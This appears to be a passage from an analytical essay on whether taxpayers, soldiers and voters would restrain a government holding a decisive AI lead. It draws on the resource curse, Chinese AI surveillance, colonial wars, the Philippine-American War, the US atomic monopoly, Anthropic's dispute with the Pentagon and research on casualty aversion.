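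Their figures give an idea of how far rich countries are from this. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If other taxes brought in as much as before, corporate tax revenue would have to grow more than threefold to reach the Norwegian share and about 23-fold to reach the Saudi one. It would need to grow less if wages, and the taxes on them, were shrinking.

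### How well the comparison with oil states holds

Oil states vary widely in how they treat their people. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a "token tax" on AI, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly over $8,000 a head from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor when their long-serving autocrats took power in the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

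Eibl and Hertog trace the difference to how much each ruler feared a revolt. Rulers in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies faced credible threats and built welfare states in response. So an autocrat who does not need his people's taxes may still share his income if he fears them. The economic version of the replacement argument therefore depends on the military one. People who have lost their jobs to AI are in a much worse position if robots and surveillance have also made revolt hopeless, as Drago and Laine expect.

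Political history also matters. According to a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti that Drago and Laine cite, most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic avoided the damage. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil. A model described by Princeton University gives a similar result for regions, in which those with more human and social capital before extraction began were much more likely to avoid the resource curse. This is mildly encouraging for the United States, which would receive its AI income with old institutions in place. In the same model, however, a shock can push a diversified economy into a dependence on one resource that it may be unable to escape.

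A reader's comment on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that two of its examples, Norway and the Congo, differ in too many other ways to prove that good institutions explain their different outcomes. Norway is also a poor guide to full automation, because its government still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse and serve in the army.

The small Gulf monarchies of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates come closer. Foreigners make up almost nine in ten residents and do most of the work, while citizens live well and have little say in what their rulers do. The Emirates also sent several hundred hired Latin American soldiers to the war in Yemen in 2015. Kant counted on citizens' reluctance to fight as a check on war. Paying outsiders to fight weakens that check, and using robots would weaken it further.

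### Surveillance and new elites in autocracies

Autocrats already use AI to control their people. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched Chinese local governments' purchases of facial recognition with records of protest. Police bought more of it after unrest, and it seemed to reduce later protest. To separate its effect from other causes, they looked at weather that normally brings people onto the streets, and found that it led to less protest in places that had bought more of the technology. The companies that won the contracts also went on to develop more software for both commercial customers and the state.

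These purchases did not prevent the protests of November 2022, when people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid restrictions. The government lifted most of the restrictions within weeks. But police later traced and detained participants, so surveillance still made joining a protest more dangerous.

Surveillance may work less well than a dictator hopes in the long run, according to Jason Anastasopoulos, a scholar of public administration whom Gultasli interviewed in *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*. A system that predicts who is dangerous will miss some real opponents and flag some harmless people. In his example, it identifies 100 real threats and wrongly flags another 100,000 people. In a country with a billion adults, that takes an error rate of only 0.01%. Some of the 100,000 may turn against the government because of how it treats them. If the government flags fewer people,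 it misses more real opponents. Anastasopoulos calls this the "autocrat's calibration dilemma". Chinese local officials make the problem worse when they hide unrest from Beijing, because the systems then learn from false data.

His main example supports him only in part. During the pandemic, officials in Henan province falsely marked people as Covid risks to stop them from protesting about a banking scandal, and public outrage forced the government to back down. Because the false marking was deliberate, the case is better evidence of how people react to abuse than to a system's mistakes. More accurate AI would also ease the dilemma, though no system will be free of errors.

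Insiders threaten dictators more than crowds do. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that, of the autocrats who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, insiders removed about two-thirds in coups, while popular uprisings removed about a tenth.

In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, José Kaire (2026) suggests that AI could weaken these insiders too, since a new source of wealth lets a leader bring in new allies and rely less on the old ones. One of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads the commission that oversees science and technology. The state promotes AI firms that serve Xi's priorities and disciplines more independent entrepreneurs. If the people who grow rich from AI owe their success to Xi, they could become an alternative base of support against the party's established elite. By Weeks's reasoning, they would also be unlikely to plot against him, because they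 might lose everything if he fell. Kaire thinks the extent of this effect is not yet known.

### How many people states still need

Armies still employ large numbers of people. *Blood and Robots* (Gartzke, 2019) describes how drones such as the Predator and the Reaper keep their operators away from the battlefield. But these drones still need operators and many other staff. The US Air Force said in 2011 that it took 168 people to keep one Predator in the air for 24 hours. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty and China about two million. Russia and Ukraine kept recruiting hundreds of thousands of soldiers even when drones were doing much of the killing.

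Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, doubts that armies can easily repeat the success of commercial AI, because AI systems need plenty of data and practice, whereas wars are rare, confusing and lawless. This is a good reason to expect automated conquest to go badly at first. The obstacle is weaker for automated policing at home, because police can collect data on the population every day and learn from their mistakes. Hacking is also easier to practise than invasion, since engineers can build as many test networks as they like.

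Governments have automated less of their administration than their announcements suggest. In 2019, President Joko Widodo of Indonesia announced a plan to replace several levels of officials with AI, but ministries mostly moved the officials into specialist posts. Anastasopoulos describes the plan as if it had been carried out. He also thinks elected leaders have a motive to automate more, because they could choose AI systems that share their preferences and so avoid officials who exercise independent judgement.

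The size of an army or civil service is a poor guide to whether anyone could stop a particular operation. A president needs only a few people to carry out a nuclear strike or a cyberattack, so in those cases AI would remove an already weak check. It would make a much greater difference to the long occupation of a hostile country.

### Whether AI also helps the people who object

Citizens can also use AI to translate appeals, search government records and plan a campaign with few staff, but there is little evidence on whether this makes opposition more effective. Anastasopoulos expects resentment of AI to spread to lawyers, programmers and other skilled workers whose jobs it threatens, which would give a government's opponents better educated and better connected allies. Von Knebel mentions the more violent possibility that autonomous weapons will spread to groups outside the state and make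 rulers fear revolt again, though terrorists would get the weapons too.

Better organisation helps only if people can still withhold something the government needs. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded about twice as often as violent ones, partly because soldiers and police were more willing to change sides. A crowd cannot persuade a drone to change sides, and a strike does little harm if AI can do the strikers' jobs. Tools that help people organise could still matter a great deal while governments need people. For example, citizens could use them to secure legal limits on automated policing while strikes are still effective.

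### Companies as new holders of leverage

If leaders concede power to those they need, some of it should pass to whoever supplies the machines. Palladium's *War by Other Means* describes power shifting from the people to the firms that make robotic soldiers. The chip industry has the clearest leverage over governments. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the chips themselves. But both are foreign, so they are not a domestic check on an American president. Chips also keep working for years after delivery, so a supplier can slow a long build-up far more easily than it can stop an attack.

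American AI companies could act as a domestic check by refusing to allow some government uses of their models, and Anthropic has tried. It signed a Pentagon contract in July 2025 and later refused to drop terms that barred the use of its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label that bars defence contractors from using its technology in their work for the Pentagon. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* notes that the government had previously associated the label with foreign adversaries.

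The Pentagon depended on Anthropic for a time. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* relayed a report in March that Claude was deeply embedded in military systems and that the Pentagon was still using it in its bombing campaign in Iran. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. A company can thus keep some control over a model after handing it over. But Anthropic had objected to only two uses, and the Pentagon still used Claude in a war.

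The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's response. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that in August Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company, and wrote that national security was no "blank check" for punishing critics. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one in a parallel case that the Pentagon had acted lawfully. The majority held that balancing the risks was up to the president and his secretary of war.

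Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

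A victory for Anthropic would protect a company that refuses, but it would not oblige any other company to refuse. The Pentagon also has contracts with three other leading developers. An order that needs 50 irreplaceable people fails if one of them refuses, but a contract that any of four companies could fill fails only if all four refuse. If each company independently refused with probability 0.5, the government would be left without a supplier only about 6% of the time. A single dominant company would have much more leverage, but its head would also be better placed to attempt the kind of coup that Forethought describes.

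Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports Anthropic's right to refuse but does not want the public to rely on it. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, he blames Congress for leaving people dependent on "the whims of private companies" by failing to pass privacy safeguards. A statute against mass surveillance would apply to all four suppliers and to the officials who wanted to hire them.

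## What elected governments did with earlier military leads

When elected governments held large military leads in the past, no machine could replace soldiers, taxpayers or officials, so people at home could refuse to fight, pay taxes or carry out orders. Several democracies still used their lead over most of Africa and Asia in the nineteenth century to conquer a great deal of territory. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it neither attacked the Soviet Union nor forced it to stop building a bomb of its own.

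### Colonial conquest

At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery lost about 50 men and killed more than 10,000. Wars against such badly armed opponents were common. In *Civilized Barbarism*, MacDonald (2023) counted an average of 9.3 new colonial wars a decade between 1816 and 2003, compared with 5.0 wars between recognised states.

James Fearon's *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (2013) helps explain why voters might accept conquest. A king who takes territory gains more people to tax. The citizens of a democracy gain nothing if the conquered people become fellow citizens, who share the services as well as the taxes. But they can gain if the democracy rules those people without giving them the vote. Suppose a country of 10 million people annexes another 10 million, and everyone pays 100 in tax.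 If the newcomers each receive services worth 100, the original citizens are no better off. If the newcomers cannot vote and receive services worth only 60, each original citizen can gain 40.

Ravlo, Gleditsch and Dorussen (2003), in *Colonial War and the Democratic Peace*, tested whether democracies fought more wars than other states against opponents outside the system of recognised states. Rosato had used wars of this kind as evidence against the democratic peace. The study compared a colonial, an imperialist and a postcolonial period. On a simple comparison, democracies fought more colonial wars than other states, but that link disappeared after controlling for other influences. After the Second World War, democracies fought such wars less often than non-democracies.

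These results suggest that democracy did not cause colonial wars, but they are not evidence that democracies showed restraint before 1945. If a democracy conquers as readily as a comparable autocracy, its being a democracy does not protect weaker peoples. Ravlo and colleagues add that colonial wars do not contradict the democratic peace if democracies saw the peoples they attacked as undemocratic. Kinsella made much the same defence against Rosato.

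Ravlo and colleagues suspect that democracies fought fewer colonial wars after 1945 because they had come to see non-European peoples differently. In *Unprecedented Development*, Szostak gives democratic institutions part of the credit for decolonisation that was often fairly peaceful, because people in Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands could vote for a different policy once they doubted the value of empire. On both accounts, voters' values had to change before elections could restrain governments. Empires had also become harder to hold, since the European powers were poorer and their opponents better armed. Voters may have turned against colonial wars partly because those wars were no longer easy to win.

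Decolonisation was also bloodier than people once thought. MacDonald found eight mass killings in colonial wars after 1945, each of at least 50,000 civilians, while an earlier study had found two. Elected governments fought in Algeria, Indonesia and Madagascar, though Portugal was a dictatorship during its last colonial wars.

Voters at home often knew little about any of this. Colonial officials described massacres as battles and claimed that prisoners they had executed had been trying to escape. When news did get through, people's reactions depended partly on who the victims were. When thousands of white civilians died in British concentration camps during the Boer War of 1899–1902, Liberal critics protested and officials tried to improve conditions. Four years after that war, colonial forces putting down a Zulu rebellion in the same region drove starving women and children back into the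 bush, and nobody objected to their use of expanding bullets. Across all his cases, MacDonald estimates that a colonial power was 46 percentage points more likely to target civilians if it saw its opponents as racially different.

### The Philippine-American War

The American conquest of the Philippines tested nearly every domestic check in turn. In December 1898, after losing a war with the United States, Spain signed a treaty handing over the islands for $20 million. Filipinos had already declared independence, and their army surrounded Manila. President William McKinley needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty.

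Opponents of the treaty had founded the Anti-Imperialist League in Boston that November, and its members included Mark Twain. PBS's *Interactive Timeline* notes that the industrialist Andrew Carnegie and former president Grover Cleveland petitioned senators to reject the treaty. According to Macmillan's American history textbook, anti-imperialist leagues formed around the country but never became a mass movement, because the war with Spain had been popular. William Jennings Bryan, the leading Democrat, thought annexation was irreversible and told his party to support the treaty.

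On 6 February 1899 the Senate rejected, by 53 votes to 30, an amendment under which Spain would have given up the Philippines, as it was giving up Cuba, without ceding them to the United States (Voteview, *55th Congress > Senate > Vote 348*). It then approved the treaty by 57 to 27 (Voteview, *55th Congress > Senate > Vote 349*). Approval required two-thirds of the 84 votes cast, or 56, so the treaty would have failed if two of its supporters had switched sides.

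Fighting between American and Filipino troops had broken out two days before the vote. A cable in New Zealand's Evening Post said that two senators had been undecided until the Filipinos' attack on Manila "practically decided the question", but an American sentry had fired the first shot. The Senate had a real veto, but senators had to decide whether to use it within two days of the battle, and most of what they knew about the battle came from the army fighting it.

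A week later, the Senate split 29 to 29 on a promise of eventual independence, and the vice-president broke the tie against it. Congress then let McKinley raise an army of up to 100,000 men, though opponents made the increase expire in mid-1901. The deadline had little effect on the war. Before it arrived, Congress authorised a larger permanent army and American troops captured the Filipino leader, Emilio Aguinaldo.

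In the presidential election of 1900, Bryan called imperialism the most important issue. McKinley beat him by 292 electoral votes to 155, a wider margin than in 1896. The economy was doing well and many voters disliked Bryan's plan to expand the money supply with silver, so the result was not a clear verdict on the war in the Philippines. It still affected the fighting, because Filipino commanders had increased their attacks before the election in the hope that American voters would choose peace, and many surrendered after McKinley won.

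In 1902 a Senate committee heard evidence that American soldiers had tortured prisoners in the Philippines. A court martial convicted General Jacob Smith, who had ordered his men to kill everyone over the age of ten on the island of Samar, but only reprimanded him. President Theodore Roosevelt then made him retire. The war killed about 4,200 Americans and 20,000 Filipino fighters, and perhaps 200,000 civilians died, many from hunger and disease. It cost about $400 million, 20 times what the United States had paid Spain for the islands.

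Domestic politics did eventually end American rule in the Philippines. Congress promised independence in 1916, and in 1934 it set a date, with support from sugar growers and trade unions that wanted to keep out Filipino goods and workers. The Philippines became independent in 1946, 47 years after the Senate vote.

Cuba fared better because Congress had acted before the war with Spain. In April 1898, when McKinley needed its permission to fight, Congress added the Teller Amendment, which disclaimed any intention of keeping the island. As PBS's *February 6, 1899* points out, the United States could not then keep Cuba without breaking its word. The amendment prevented annexation, and American troops left in 1902, but the United States still dominated Cuba. It made Cuba lease it a naval base and accept an American right to intervene.

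### Whether a wider franchise would have made a difference

A defender of the democratic peace could answer that the United States of 1900 was barely a democracy. About 14 million of the country's 76 million people voted in that year's election. Women could vote for president in only four states, and Southern states were taking the vote away from Black men. Gleditsch (2008), in *Peace and Democracy*, notes that some studies of the democratic peace have counted a country as democratic when as few as 10% of its people could vote.

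Some evidence suggests that giving women the vote makes governments more peaceful. *The Suffragist peace* (2020) combines survey experiments with data on international conflict. Women were generally less willing than men to support threats or start conflicts, and democracies in which women could vote were more peaceful, towards each other and in general. If this is right, nineteenth-century conquests by governments that only men elected are weaker evidence of how a modern democracy would use a lead.

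But if countries without universal suffrage do not count as democracies, their peaceful relations with one another do not count as evidence for the democratic peace either. The theory may lose little evidence this way, since Gowa (2000), in *Ballots and Bullets*, found that before 1914 democracies were as likely as other states to get into armed conflicts with each other. Gleditsch himself thinks that competition between parties does more for peace than the share of people who can vote, and the United States had plenty of party competition in 1900.

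Universal suffrage did not end colonial war. Dutch women had been voting for over 20 years when the Netherlands tried to retake Indonesia after 1945, and French women gained the vote in 1944, before the wars in Indochina and Algeria. The people who suffered most in these wars usually had no equal vote in the colonizing country, and people dominated by a foreign state using AI would have no vote in that state either. A wider franchise therefore makes the colonial record a less worrying precedent only to the extent that voters care about foreigners or expect to suffer themselves.

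### Domestic politics during the atomic monopoly

In 1945 the United States had a larger advantage than any democracy before it. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) describes Europe in ruins, Britain close to financial crisis and the Soviet Union struggling to rebuild, while the United States had come through the war relatively unscathed. It was also the only country with the atomic bomb, and its leaders knew that this monopoly would not last.

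Voters who wanted their relatives home did a great deal to reduce American military power, though they were not trying to limit the bomb. When the army slowed its discharges in January 1946, thousands of soldiers demonstrated in Manila, Paris and Frankfurt, and families put heavy pressure on members of Congress. The armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in mid-1947. Congress let conscription lapse that year and restored it in 1948. These cuts made an invasion of the Soviet Union impossible, but they also made American plans depend more on the bomb, which needed far fewer people.

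Public opinion on the bomb was mixed. The National WWII Museum's *Should Atomic Bombs Never Be Used as a Weapon?* reports an October 1945 poll in which nearly 70% thought nobody should use atomic weapons again. Yet in a *Fortune* poll two months later, nearly a quarter of respondents wished the United States had dropped many more bombs before Japan could surrender. Neither question was about a surprise attack on the Soviet Union, a former ally. Gallup polls in the early 1950s, when relations were far worse, found that only a small minority favoured starting a war with the Soviet Union.

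An early bill in Congress would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic energy, and scientists who had worked on the bomb successfully campaigned against it. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, passed within a year of Hiroshima, gave the bombs to a civilian commission and set up a congressional committee to oversee the commission. In 1948 the military asked to hold the weapons itself, and President Harry Truman refused.

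The Act restrained generals much more than it restrained the president. He could order the commission to hand over bombs whenever he thought national defence required it, and the Act did not oblige him to ask Congress before using them. Hardly any legislators knew how many bombs there were.

Some officials wanted to use the American atomic monopoly. In 1946 Leslie Groves, the general who had run the bomb project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any potentially hostile country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. Henry Stimson, the departing secretary of war, had argued in September 1945 for approaching Moscow directly about sharing control of atomic energy, but other cabinet members disagreed. In 1946 the United States offered the United Nations a plan to put atomic energy under international control, but it would have kept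 its own bombs until inspections were in place, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

According to Gentile, a historian of American air power, the idea of preventive war was widespread among planners. But leaders often spoke of it cryptically, because Americans believed that their country should never strike the first blow. This is some evidence for the normative side of democratic peace theory. The norm made it difficult for officials to advocate such a war openly, though they still thought about it.

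Advocates of preventive war became bolder after the American atomic monopoly ended. In 1950, Time's *Background For War* set out their case, including the argument that American atomic superiority would never be greater. That August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, gave a speech suggesting that the country start a war to compel peace. Truman disowned the speech and later sent Matthews to Ireland as ambassador. The air force suspended General Orville Anderson, who had talked about destroying Soviet atomic sites. Truman then told the country that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries".

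### The claim that democracies do not start preventive wars

The political scientist Randall Schweller made much the same claim in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), which considers how a declining dominant state responds when a challenger is catching up. On strictly strategic grounds, the dominant state should attack while it still can. Schweller argued that authoritarian leaders have often preferred to do so, but that no democracy has ever started such a war. Democracies have instead accommodated the challenger, formed defensive alliances or built up their own forces, depending on the challenger's type of government.

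Several wars look like exceptions. Israel attacked Egypt in 1956, a year after Egypt arranged to buy large quantities of Soviet-bloc weapons. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons it feared Iraq might one day use or pass on, after the Senate authorised force by 77 votes to 23. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the US bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 also look like exceptions, though neither was a full-scale invasion.

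Schweller could reply that neither Iraq nor Iran was about to overtake the United States, and that Israel in 1956 was not a dominant power in decline. That would answer these counterexamples, but hardly any democracies have been dominant powers facing a challenger, mainly Britain before 1914 and the United States after 1945. The absence of preventive wars in so few cases is weak evidence for his rule.

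In most of the exceptions, the attacker expected a fairly quick success against an opponent that could do it little damage, as selectorate theorists would predict. The American public did not treat the invasion of Iraq as something only dictators do. Scott Silverstone argued in a 2007 book on American debates about preventive war that the norm against it was strong under Truman and Eisenhower but had weakened greatly by 2003.

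### Why the United States held back

Truman had strong military reasons not to attack the Soviet Union, whatever voters thought. The United States had about nine atomic bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, and few aircraft that could carry them. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities could kill up to 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30–40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning Western Europe.

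The bomb was also disappointing as a threat. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* describes how Truman expected it to bring a great geopolitical advantage and did not foresee how angrily Stalin would react. During the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but the ones it sent could not carry atomic bombs. The Soviet Union did not lift the blockade until May 1949, after an airlift had kept the city supplied.

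These obstacles are probably enough to explain why there was no preventive war before 1949. Even a president with no domestic opposition would have had good reason to reject one. Voters contributed by pressing for demobilisation, which left fewer troops to defend Europe, but most voters were not trying to protect the Soviet Union.

The following years are more informative because bombs were no longer scarce. The United States had about 300 warheads in 1950 and more than 1,100 in 1953, when the Soviet Union had perhaps 120. NSC-68, a secret government strategy paper of April 1950, rejected preventive war on moral and military grounds, arguing that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and was unlikely to make the Soviet Union surrender. In September 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower wondered privately whether the country might have a duty to future generations to start a war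 at the best moment, but his government formally rejected preventive war the next year.

Domestic norms may have done more to prevent an attack after the monopoly than during it. But by then the Soviet Union could retaliate, so fear is a good explanation too. NSC-68 also predicted that Americans would probably rally behind the war effort even after a surprise attack that many of them found repugnant. The officials who knew the options best therefore didn't expect voters to stop a preventive war.

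No president in these years had a chance to defeat the Soviet Union easily and safely, so the atomic monopoly doesn't show what a president would do with such a chance. McKinley took something closer to such a chance in the Philippines, where the war turned out to be long but his opponents could not attack the United States itself.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

China has nuclear weapons, so for now its position is closer to the Soviet Union's after 1949 than to the Philippines'. An American president would have military reasons to hold back even if nobody at home objected. If an AI lead ever made it possible to disarm China, those military reasons would disappear, and there is little evidence that domestic checks alone would be enough to restrain a president.

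Demobilisation has no obvious equivalent for AI. Families wanted soldiers home because each month of service kept a son or husband from ordinary life. A data centre that can support a cyberattack also earns money in peacetime, and running it does not separate families. Voters may object to data centres because of their electricity use or their effect on jobs, but these objections apply as much to commercial AI as to military AI.

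The norm against striking first might survive, but it applies most clearly to bombs and invasions. A president who used AI to disable a rival's laboratories or block its supply of chips could deny having attacked. Colonial officials used euphemisms for the same purpose, and they controlled much of the information that reached voters. Satellite images and leaked messages now make massacres harder to hide, but cyber operations don't leave visible casualties.

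A seven-month AI lead would also give Congress less time to act than the atomic monopoly did. That monopoly lasted four years, and Congress took one year to pass a law about who would hold the bombs. At that speed, the AI lead would end before Congress had finished. The Teller Amendment took days because McKinley was waiting for permission to fight, and legislators could attach a condition to it. Congress would have similar leverage over a president's use of an AI lead only while he still needed its money or consent to build that lead.

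## Whether voters object when force looks cheap and safe

The American families who demanded demobilisation in 1946 would have had little to protest about if machines had garrisoned Germany and Japan.

People turn against a war because their own soldiers are dying, because they have to pay for it, or because they think it is wrong. If machines fought a short and successful campaign, few soldiers on the winning side would die and most voters might never notice the cost, so opposition would come mostly from people who thought the war was wrong.

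Researchers have tested these motives with survey experiments. They describe an invented conflict, vary one detail at random, and compare the answers of people who read different versions. This isolates the effect of the detail well, but it cannot show how the same people would react after weeks of news coverage and speeches.

### Wars that somebody else pays for

Kant expected citizens to be cautious about war because they would bear its burdens. Jonathan Caverley, in *Democratic Militarism* (2014), considers what happens when most of them bear very little. He argues that the voter with the median income is at least as likely as a despot to choose an aggressive policy if she can get others to pay for it.

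Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risks because someone else bears the losses. In Caverley's theory, a government can shift the burden away from the median voter by replacing soldiers with equipment, so that fewer people from ordinary families have to fight, and by paying for the equipment with taxes that fall mainly on the rich. The median voter pays a smaller share of those taxes when incomes are more unequal.

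A hypothetical example shows how the median voter might come to prefer the more expensive war. Suppose everyone pays the same rate of income tax and she earns two-thirds of the average income, so she pays two-thirds of the average tax bill. Victory is worth $800 to every citizen. The human burden in the table covers military service and the risk of losing a relative, expressed in dollars.

| | War with soldiers | War with machines |
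|---|---|---|
| Average tax bill | $600 | $1,100 |
| Human burden per citizen | $500 | $50 |
| Average total burden | $1,100 | $1,150 |
| Median voter's tax bill | $400 | $733 |
| Median voter's total burden | $900 | $783 |
| Does she support a war worth $800 to her? | No | Yes |

The war with machines is a worse deal for the country, but the median voter supports it because richer taxpayers cover the difference. AI could strengthen this effect. If it made a few owners so rich that the median voter earned only a third of the average income, her burden in that war would fall to about $417, and she would support it for a much smaller prize.

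Caverley collects polls which suggest that most voters have already felt little effect from recent wars. In September 2011, after a decade of fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, half of Americans said the two wars had made very little difference to their lives. Even in 1967, with conscription in force, only 44% said the Vietnam War had affected them personally, and those people mentioned inflation more often than casualties. But deaths can evidently trouble people whom a war hardly affects. When the same pollsters asked what troubled people most about the war, 31% named casualties or killing and only 7% named its rising cost.

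France deliberately shielded its voters from the Algerian war. Between 1955 and 1957 it multiplied its troops there by two and a half but its spending by nearly eight. Middle-class families obtained exemptions from service, and local recruits filled 90% of the units that pacified the countryside. In September 1957, 51% of French respondents called Algeria the country's most important problem, but only 9% called it the most important for themselves and their families. France still gave up Algeria in 1962.

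Machines may also be the wrong tool for the wars that voters accept because the burden on them seems small. In *The Myth of Military Myopia*, Caverley argues that moral hazard leads democracies, especially the United States, to keep using heavy firepower against insurgents even though it is poorly suited to fighting them. A state with an AI lead could make the same mistake, winning quickly and then failing to govern the place it had conquered.

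Caverley's evidence that voters actively want such policies is less secure. Political Violence at a Glance's *Democracy and Militarism* reports his finding that people with lower incomes were more likely to support aggressive bargaining backed by threats. Reviewing his book in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 12*, Lake, Coyne and colleagues (2016) admire it but doubt that the median voter has so much influence. Lake notes that the economic model behind the book has failed most tests in other policy areas. Poorer voters do not reliably tax the rich for their own benefit, partly because sales and payroll taxes fall on everyone and partly because the rich have other ways to influence governments.

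Elizabeth Saunders, another reviewer, separates a strong and a weak version of the book's claim. In the strong version, voters who pay little push their leaders towards war, while in the weak version they become inattentive and let the leader decide. Saunders finds the weak version more plausible, because most voters know little about foreign policy and take their opinions from politicians they trust. Caverley's clearest evidence for the strong version comes from Israel, where voters care far more about national security than voters in most democracies do.

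A leader with an AI lead would need only the weak version to be true, because voters who did not care would not stop him, even if they never asked for a war. Caverley expects the weak version to produce more varied behaviour, not necessarily more aggression, since policy would depend on what whoever held office wanted. A foreign government would then have to judge the president, and could learn little from the voters. Lake thinks autocracies are probably still more aggressive than democracies, because the ruler and his rich supporters can make the poor pay and fight.

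Voters are less willing to support a war when the government taxes them to pay for it. *Borrowing Support for War* (Flores-Macías and Kreps, 2017) used experiments in the United States and Britain to compare attitudes to wars financed by taxes and by borrowing. According to a summary in Peace Science Digest, *War Finance Methods and Public Support for War*, support was around 15% lower with taxes, which is enough to turn a narrow majority into a minority. The drop was similar across parties, types of conflict and both countries.

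Governments seem to know this. Texas National Security Review's *How Are America's Wars Financed?* describes Sarah Kreps's argument that the United States has usually borrowed to pay for its wars since the Second World War. Congress did raise taxes for the Korean War, and it added an income tax surcharge in 1968, during the Vietnam War. But the George W. Bush administration cut taxes and paid for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq entirely with new debt.

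The US government might not need to raise taxes or borrow to pay for an attack that relied on an AI lead. American companies and their investors pay for most of the country's AI data centres, and they expect to recover the money from ordinary customers. A president who used that computing power against another country would add little to the budget, so voters would see no added cost to object to. This applies best to cyber operations, because the government would still have to pay for a fleet of military robots.

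### Casualties and weapons without crews

News of soldiers' deaths turns people against a war. *Losing on the Home Front*, a study of the international force in Afghanistan, found that battlefield casualties increased both media coverage of the conflict and public demand for withdrawal. When casualties coincided with a major sporting match, the media covered the war less and the casualties had a significantly weaker effect on opinion. Deaths therefore restrain a government only if voters hear about them, and a campaign without deaths would give editors less reason to cover the war.

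Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argued in an influential article on the Iraq war that Americans tolerate casualties much better when they expect to win. A large AI lead would weaken this motive to object in two ways, by reducing the number of deaths and by making those that still occurred seem worthwhile.

In a series of experiments published by the US Army War College in 2015, James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke tested whether drones make Americans more willing to use force. Respondents supported drone attacks more readily than attacks that put ground troops in danger. The difference in support between drones and piloted aircraft was smaller, probably because pilots are already fairly safe over a country with weak air defences. If this pattern holds, AI will change opinion most where it replaces infantry, as in a long occupation.

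Drones also appeal to elected politicians. In *Killer drones*, Sauer and Schörnig (2012) found that 24 of the 34 countries that owned medium or heavy drones were democracies. Wealth explains part of this, since rich countries can afford the technology and most are democratic. But Sauer and Schörnig point out that in 2004 the US Army cancelled a fast, stealthy helicopter and turned to drones that were slower and easier to detect. They conclude that drones offered something besides better technology.

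In Sauer and Schörnig's account, drones appeal to democracies because they satisfy several democratic preferences at once. Drones seem to save money. They keep soldiers away from the enemy, so leaders have less to fear from public opinion. And because a drone can circle for hours without risk to a pilot, its operators can wait until few civilians are near the target, which helps them comply with the laws of war. Supporters of the democratic peace theory cite thrift, casualty aversion and respect for law as reasons why democracies avoid war. Sauer and Schörnig argue that the same preferences lead democracies to buy weapons that make war easier to start.

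Sauer and Schörnig expect a low tolerance for casualties mainly in wars of choice, such as humanitarian interventions. In a war for national survival, democratic publics accept heavy losses. A war to dominate another country using an AI lead would usually be a war of choice. Fear of casualties now restrains leaders most in such wars, so automation would remove the most restraint there. Their example is the 2011 bombing of Libya, when the White House argued that it did not need permission from Congress, partly because it had sent no ground troops and American forces were in little danger.

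Their article is theoretical, but some of its predictions about how drones would disappoint democracies can be checked. They were right that rivals would soon copy the technology and that the savings were doubtful, since each drone needed a large staff on the ground. It is harder to tell how many operations democratic leaders would have rejected if drones had not existed.

*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted to the RAND School of Public Policy in 2023, approaches the same question with a mathematical model of two major powers confronting each other over a third country. Autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving a power's chance of success, reducing the economic cost of war or increasing the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is certain. The author advises the United States to focus less on making the fighting itself cheaper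 and more on improving its chance of success and making mobilisation cheaper, which would make its promise to defend the third country more credible.

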